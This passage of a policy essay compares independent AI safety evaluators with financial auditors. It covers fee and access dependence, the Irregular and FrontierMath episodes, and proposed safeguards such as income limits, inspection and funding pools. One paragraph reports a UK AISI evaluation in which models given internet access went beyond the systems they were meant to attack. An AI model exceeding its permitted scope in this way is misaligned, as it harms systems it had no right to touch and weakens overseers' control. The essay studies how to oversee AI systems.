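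The developers may also have had few alternatives. Sundeep Bhimireddy, an AI director at the startup Von, said that few organisations can do security tests at this level. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's, lists METR and Apollo Research as having similar expertise, but neither specialises in cyberattacks, so neither is a ready substitute. UK AISI and CAISI can do some of the work, but they are government institutes, which a developer can't simply hire.

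A shortage of evaluators weakens punishment after a scandal, as a shortage of auditors did in Japan. The same shortage can protect a strict evaluator, because the developer would struggle to find a more lenient replacement. This protection is limited if the developer can choose to have no outside evaluation.

It is also early to judge, since EY's German clients took about two years to leave and only five months had passed since the first disclosure about Irregular. Japan's regulator had suspended ChuoAoyama, but no regulator had suspended Irregular.

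### An error is not leniency

The clients' response to Irregular is weak evidence of how they would treat an evaluator that had softened a verdict. Irregular's error embarrassed all four developers and did not make any of their models look safer. It gave developers no new reason to distrust Irregular's scores if they wanted a strict evaluator, or to like Irregular if they wanted a lenient one.

Fee dependence isn't needed to explain the error either. UK AISI, which takes no income from developers, had a similar failure in July 2026. It had given models internet access to make its tests realistic, and some models went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. AISI counted 19 such events, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Its monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and its staff contained it within about an hour.

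Clients may also affect quality less directly, through time pressure. Lahav blamed it, along with human error. Auditors in the Cohen Commission's survey also blamed time pressure for careless work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular doesn't say who sets its deadlines, but a developer waiting to release a model has an interest in short ones. An evaluator that depends on a few such clients may find it hard to ask for more time.

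Irregular's handling of the news bears more directly on independence. On August 7 it declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). ITPro reported that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer (*AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*). Google confirmed its own incidents only in September. Irregular then said it had told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

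Irregular says it held back its own account until all relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. Security contractors often leave disclosure to the customer, so this may be ordinary practice. Even so, the companies that paid for Irregular's tests determined when the public learned about a fault in them. UK AISI, by contrast, told OpenAI about its incident on August 3 and reported it publicly the next day.

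When Irregular's account did appear, outsiders could check little of it. Woodward, an academic, complained to The Record that it included no dates and no way to verify the improvements, and that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no publication date.

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence that Irregular can give the same client both good and bad news. The model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model's offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". Irregular had earlier judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not pose a significant risk of this kind.

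But OpenAI had already announced special precautions because of Astra's cyber abilities, so the bad news matched the client's own account. Irregular also thanked OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security", though an honest evaluator might well do the same. A verdict clearly worse than the developer's own would be much stronger evidence of independence.

### People besides the developers

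The best argument for optimism is that evaluators care what other people think of them, and some of those people are unusually well placed to judge. Foundations pay for evaluations because they want to know about dangers. An evaluator that hid one would defeat the purpose of the grant, so a foundation might withdraw all its money where a developer would withdraw none. In the example with 12*Q* from donors and governments, if the evaluator lost all of that money but nothing from the other developers, the chance of exposure needed to deter it from hiding a danger would fall to about 8%.

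Governments can pay evaluators and check their work. CAISI and UK AISI have their own technical staff and test developers' safeguards directly, as Anthropic has described. If an institute commissions work from an evaluator and later gets a very different result on the same model, it can ask for the evaluator's records and end the contract. Few of Harrow's shareholders could do anything similar with its auditor.

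Researchers' concern for their own careers may also discipline evaluators. The field is small, and someone who helped bury a result would probably have to look for their next job among people who know the work. This should make a cover-up harder to organise, because managers would need the silence of staff who have their own reputations to protect. But developers are among the best-paying employers in the field, so the hope of working for one can also give researchers a reason to stay silent.

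FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Epoch AI built for OpenAI, is an example of experts holding an evaluator to account. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI acknowledged the funding in a revised version of its paper.

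In January 2025, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI researchers, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that this had been a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

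Exposure came fairly quickly, about ten weeks after the announcement, and from interested people rather than a regulator or another client. But they had a clue, because Epoch AI had already named OpenAI in the paper. If the contract had required permanent secrecy, exposure might have taken much longer.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account of who owned the problems and who could see them, but it did not visibly lose business. It kept OpenAI as a client and later gained Google DeepMind. If Epoch AI had been caught falsifying a score, developers' willingness to keep hiring it would suggest a *λ* near zero. But nobody showed that the funding had changed the problems or the results, so clients were forgiving something less serious than leniency, as they were with Irregular.

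In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own December test, and that the two tests used different versions of the model and the problem set. Even so, three months after the criticism, Epoch AI published a much less flattering figure than its funder had. The criticism may have made Epoch AI keener to show its independence, or it might have published such a figure anyway.

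## Which of auditing's rules on fee dependence would fit AI evaluators?

Auditing relies on regulation as well as reputation. Regulators limit how much an accounting firm may earn from one client, restrict what else it may sell to that client, and inspect its work. But most of these rules deal with fees, whereas an AI evaluator may depend on a developer mainly for access to unreleased models.

### Limits on income from one client

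Limits on fee dependence are typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, as Brundage and colleagues note. The consequences of exceeding them vary:

| Rules | Threshold for a listed client | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| International ethics code for accountants | More than 15% for two years in a row | The firm tells the client's board, makes the dependence public and considers an outside review before it signs the second year's opinion. After five years it normally has to resign. |
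| EU audit regulation | More than 15% for three years in a row | The firm tells the audit committee, which considers a review by another auditor. If the fees stay above 15%, the committee can keep the firm for at most two more years. |
| UK Ethical Standard | Regularly more than 10% | The firm has to give up the audit. Between 5% and 10%, it has to tell the client's board and consider safeguards. |

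For unlisted clients, the UK limit is 15%. If a partner's pay depends on the profits of only part of the firm, the UK standard compares the client's fees with that part's income. This could have mattered at Andersen, where Enron provided about 0.6% of the whole firm's revenue, far below any of these limits. But its $52 million in fees would have exceeded 15% of the Houston office's income unless that office earned at least $347 million a year.

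AI evaluators would find such limits hard to meet. Even if every client paid the same amount, an evaluator would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the usual thresholds suit an industry with so few frontier developers, and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

They also suggest that an evaluator could depend less on each developer by working for other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. Suppose four developers each pay an evaluator $3 million a year, or 25% of its income. If the evaluator also earned $8 million a year from other sources, each developer's share would fall to 15%, and if it earned $18 million, the share would fall to 10%.

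Whether that makes the evaluator more honest depends on who pays the extra money. If the $8 million comes from customers who would also leave after a scandal, the evaluator has about 5.7 times as much business to lose as any one developer provides. Assuming it would lose half of that business if exposed, a 35% chance of exposure is enough to deter it from giving way, compared with 67% before. If the new customers don't care about its reputation with developers, the chance needed stays at 67%. The extra income would still help the evaluator survive the loss of a client, but it wouldn't increase the penalty for leniency.

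A 15% limit can therefore prevent extreme dependence, but it can't ensure honesty by itself. It would also shut out new evaluators if it applied immediately, because an evaluator's first client provides all of its income. The international and EU rules avoid this by letting audit firms exceed the threshold for a few years, and an AI rule could do the same.

None of these limits covers access, so METR would meet any of them and still depend on developers.

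### Restrictions on what else the firm can sell

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned American accounting firms from selling certain services to the listed companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work and running the client's internal audits. Tax advice is still legal if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want a similar ban on AI evaluators selling advice or help with fixing problems to the companies they evaluate. It would suit AI evaluators fairly well, because it would stop them from judging safeguards they had designed or sold. The mixed evidence on auditors' consulting fees supports this narrow ban better than a broad one.

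Banning evaluators from selling other services to the developers they evaluate would cost them more than a similar ban costs auditors. A large accounting firm that can't consult for one client can sell the same service to thousands of other companies. An evaluator that builds tools for monitoring AI agents has far fewer potential customers, and may need that income to pay for its research. The ban also wouldn't address evaluators' reliance on developers for access to models, unless it barred them from accepting free use of those models. They would then have to find the money to pay for that use.

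### Independent directors and second reviewers

An AI developer could let independent directors choose its evaluator, as a listed company's audit committee chooses the auditor. If those directors also decided when to grant or withdraw access to models, they could protect the evaluator's access as well as its fees.

AI developers already have bodies that might hire the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to groups such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But hearing concerns is a weaker role than hiring the evaluator. Enron's audit committee also showed that directors don't always stand up to management.

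Auditors of listed companies also need a second reviewer's approval before they issue an opinion. In the United States, the reviewer is usually another partner at the same firm, who may want to keep the client. The outside review in the international ethics code is a better model for a small evaluator, whose staff probably all depend on the same few developers.

But an outside reviewer would often depend on those developers too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised organisations. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent fund choose and pay a panel of evaluators to review disputed findings, which would remove the reviewer's dependence on developers' fees. The panel would also need a right to examine the original test records, so that the developer could not block the review by denying access.

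### Disclosure

American listed companies must publish the fees they pay their auditors, which lets investors judge an auditor's dependence on a client but doesn't prevent it. A similar rule for AI evaluators would cost little to introduce, but it would need to make them disclose each developer's share of their income, not just the names of the companies that paid them.

Disclosure can also cover access fairly easily. An evaluator could list the free access it received and state whether the developer could withdraw it at any time. The developer could announce when it stopped working with an evaluator and explain why, much as listed companies have to report a change of auditor. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear that a developer would quietly punish it for a critical report.

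### Inspection by a public body

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the PCAOB, which inspects the largest accounting firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't have to please the auditors it inspects.

Inspection seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared those firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients managed earnings less. This is better evidence than a comparison of the years before and after 2002, when many other rules also changed. But countries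 that admitted inspectors may also have been tightening their own supervision, and the study doesn't show whether inspection matters more for important clients.

The Gujarat experiment, in which engineers repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings, also suggests that inspection helps, although the experiment changed auditors' pay and appointment too. But inspection has limits, and the PCAOB was still finding many deficient audits two decades after its inspections began.

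Inspection is the most likely of these safeguards to deal with both kinds of dependence, because an inspector can find a softened verdict whether the evaluator was protecting a fee or its access. Suppose the penalty for a dishonest report is losing the right to evaluate anyone. The chance of being caught would then have to be at least 33% to deter an evaluator with four equally valuable developers as clients, and about 18% to deter one that gets 15% of its income from each client. A public inspector could probably catch dishonest reports that often, because there are few enough outside evaluations for it to re-examine most of the important ones.

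However, PCAOB inspectors work from detailed auditing standards. An inspector of AI evaluators could check whether a team ran the tests it described and reported all the results, but showing that the team chose too easy a test would be much harder. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should write down their methods before testing and record any later changes. An inspector could then check the work against that record, and it would be harder for evaluators to lower a threshold after seeing the results.

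### When the client withholds evidence

The auditing rule that would most help AI evaluators get access may be one about withheld evidence rather than fees. If a client refuses to provide important evidence, the auditor has to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. The SEC doesn't normally accept either from a listed company, so the refusal hurts the company more than the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer withholds information without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and would treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a developer grant every access request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it share that reason with the evaluator.

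Any of these measures would make it harder for a developer to win an argument by withholding evidence. But they work properly only if the developer has to obtain a completed evaluation, because otherwise a developer that dislikes the evaluator's requests can end the project.

### What AI has so far

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators founded in December 2025, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough access, computing power and time to do the work properly, and they should control their own methods and conclusions. Their payment must not depend on the results, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

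SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it states in every public report whether it received funding for the work. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether any removal materially affects the report's conclusions. These commitments are useful, but nobody outside the forum has to follow them.

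Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, note that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has enough access. They ask whether someone else can take away the money, computing power or models that an evaluator needs. Under their scheme, a charitable grant counts as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, but credits from a developer count only partly as its own.

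Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to 12 African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from the definition of independence, which requires that evaluators can continue without a provider's approval. But the distinction is useful for an organisation like METR, whose donations and free access to models would count differently.

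Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires yearly audits starting in 2028. The developer retains the auditor, which must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Read strictly, that phrase could rule out any auditor paid by the developer. If it only means that the auditor can't own shares in the developer, it doesn't address fee dependence. Regulators or courts may have to decide which reading applies. One way to define financial independence would be to limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from any one client.

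According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state designate qualified evaluators, called independent verification organisations, but doesn't require developers to use them. A second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says instead that SB 813 failed. It describes a version in which the attorney general would have accredited the organisations, and developers that met their standards would have gained protection from lawsuits. The law that Kalkar and colleagues describe gives accreditation to a different state agency, so the two accounts may refer to different versions of the bill.

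Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, provided they can find qualified evaluators. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the code also says developers should give outside evaluators free access to test these models. The rules on independence are less settled, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts that June to help decide how independent such evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

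The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, but no regulator enforces them. Kalkar and colleagues warn that endorsing self-regulation in this way could devalue independent verification.

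That same month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to an ongoing arrangement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator controlling the text. Embedded evaluators have more access to lose, so they need these protections more than evaluators who test models from outside.

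| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Is dependence limited or disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Left to the parties | Left to the parties, but payment can't depend on results | Evaluators disclose financial dependence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Auditor must be "financially independent" |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Usually the developer | Evaluator must show independence to be designated |
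| White House accord | Company | Company | No enforceable limit |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Varies; donors fund METR | Depends on each agreement |
| Pooled fund | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Removes fee dependence on any one developer |
| Payment by insurers | Insurer | Insurer, from developers' premiums | Evaluator depends on the insurer instead |

### Should developers pay?

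The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by a licensed verification organisation. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that this would create a market for verification and attract experts who now mostly work for developers. Competition could also push verifiers to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation on verification organisations.

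The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, but those that remain still compete for the same few clients. Kalkar and colleagues point out that credit rating agencies were government-designated before the 2008 crisis, and issuers could still go to another agency if they disliked a rating.

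An earlier draft of the bill would also have protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such protection might encourage more organisations to enter the market, but it would remove one of the few penalties for carelessness in a field where reputation is already a weak restraint.

### Should the industry pay into a common fund?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At the spending levels of the time, this would have been about $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and periodically move them to a different developer.

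A developer could no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. An evaluator paid entirely by the fund would exceed a simple 15% limit on income from one payer, even though no developer could threaten that income. Any limit should therefore be based on who can take the money away, who is not always the payer.

Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, and have an independent non-profit run it. Voluntary contributions can stop, though. Meta set up an irrevocable trust with an initial $130 million for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust protects money already paid, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to keep adding money. They would make contributions to an AI fund compulsory and give neither developers nor evaluators a role in running it.

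A compulsory fund would still concentrate power in whoever ran it. An evaluator that disagreed with the administrator could lose all its evaluation work at once, and a government that controlled the fund might favour evaluators whose views it liked. Rotation would also require each new team to spend time learning a developer's systems. The fund wouldn't solve the problem of access unless the law also required developers to admit the evaluators the fund sent.

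### Should insurers pay?

The Institute for Law and AI instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks may lose money on claims, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. It could also refuse to cover a developer that withheld access. If developers legally needed that cover, they would have a strong reason to grant access.

Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance can easily provide this incentive, because AI risks may be global and affect many policyholders at once. They argue that insurance would need strong liability laws, since an insurer has little reason to investigate harms that the developer can't be made to pay for.

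Insurers also care less about losses above the amount they cover. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while the total expected damage is $100 million. An evaluation that costs $2 million and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

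Insurers would also compete for a few very large customers. An insurer that demanded a thorough evaluation could lose a developer to a less strict competitor, especially if serious accidents were so rare that the competitor might collect premiums for years before paying a claim.
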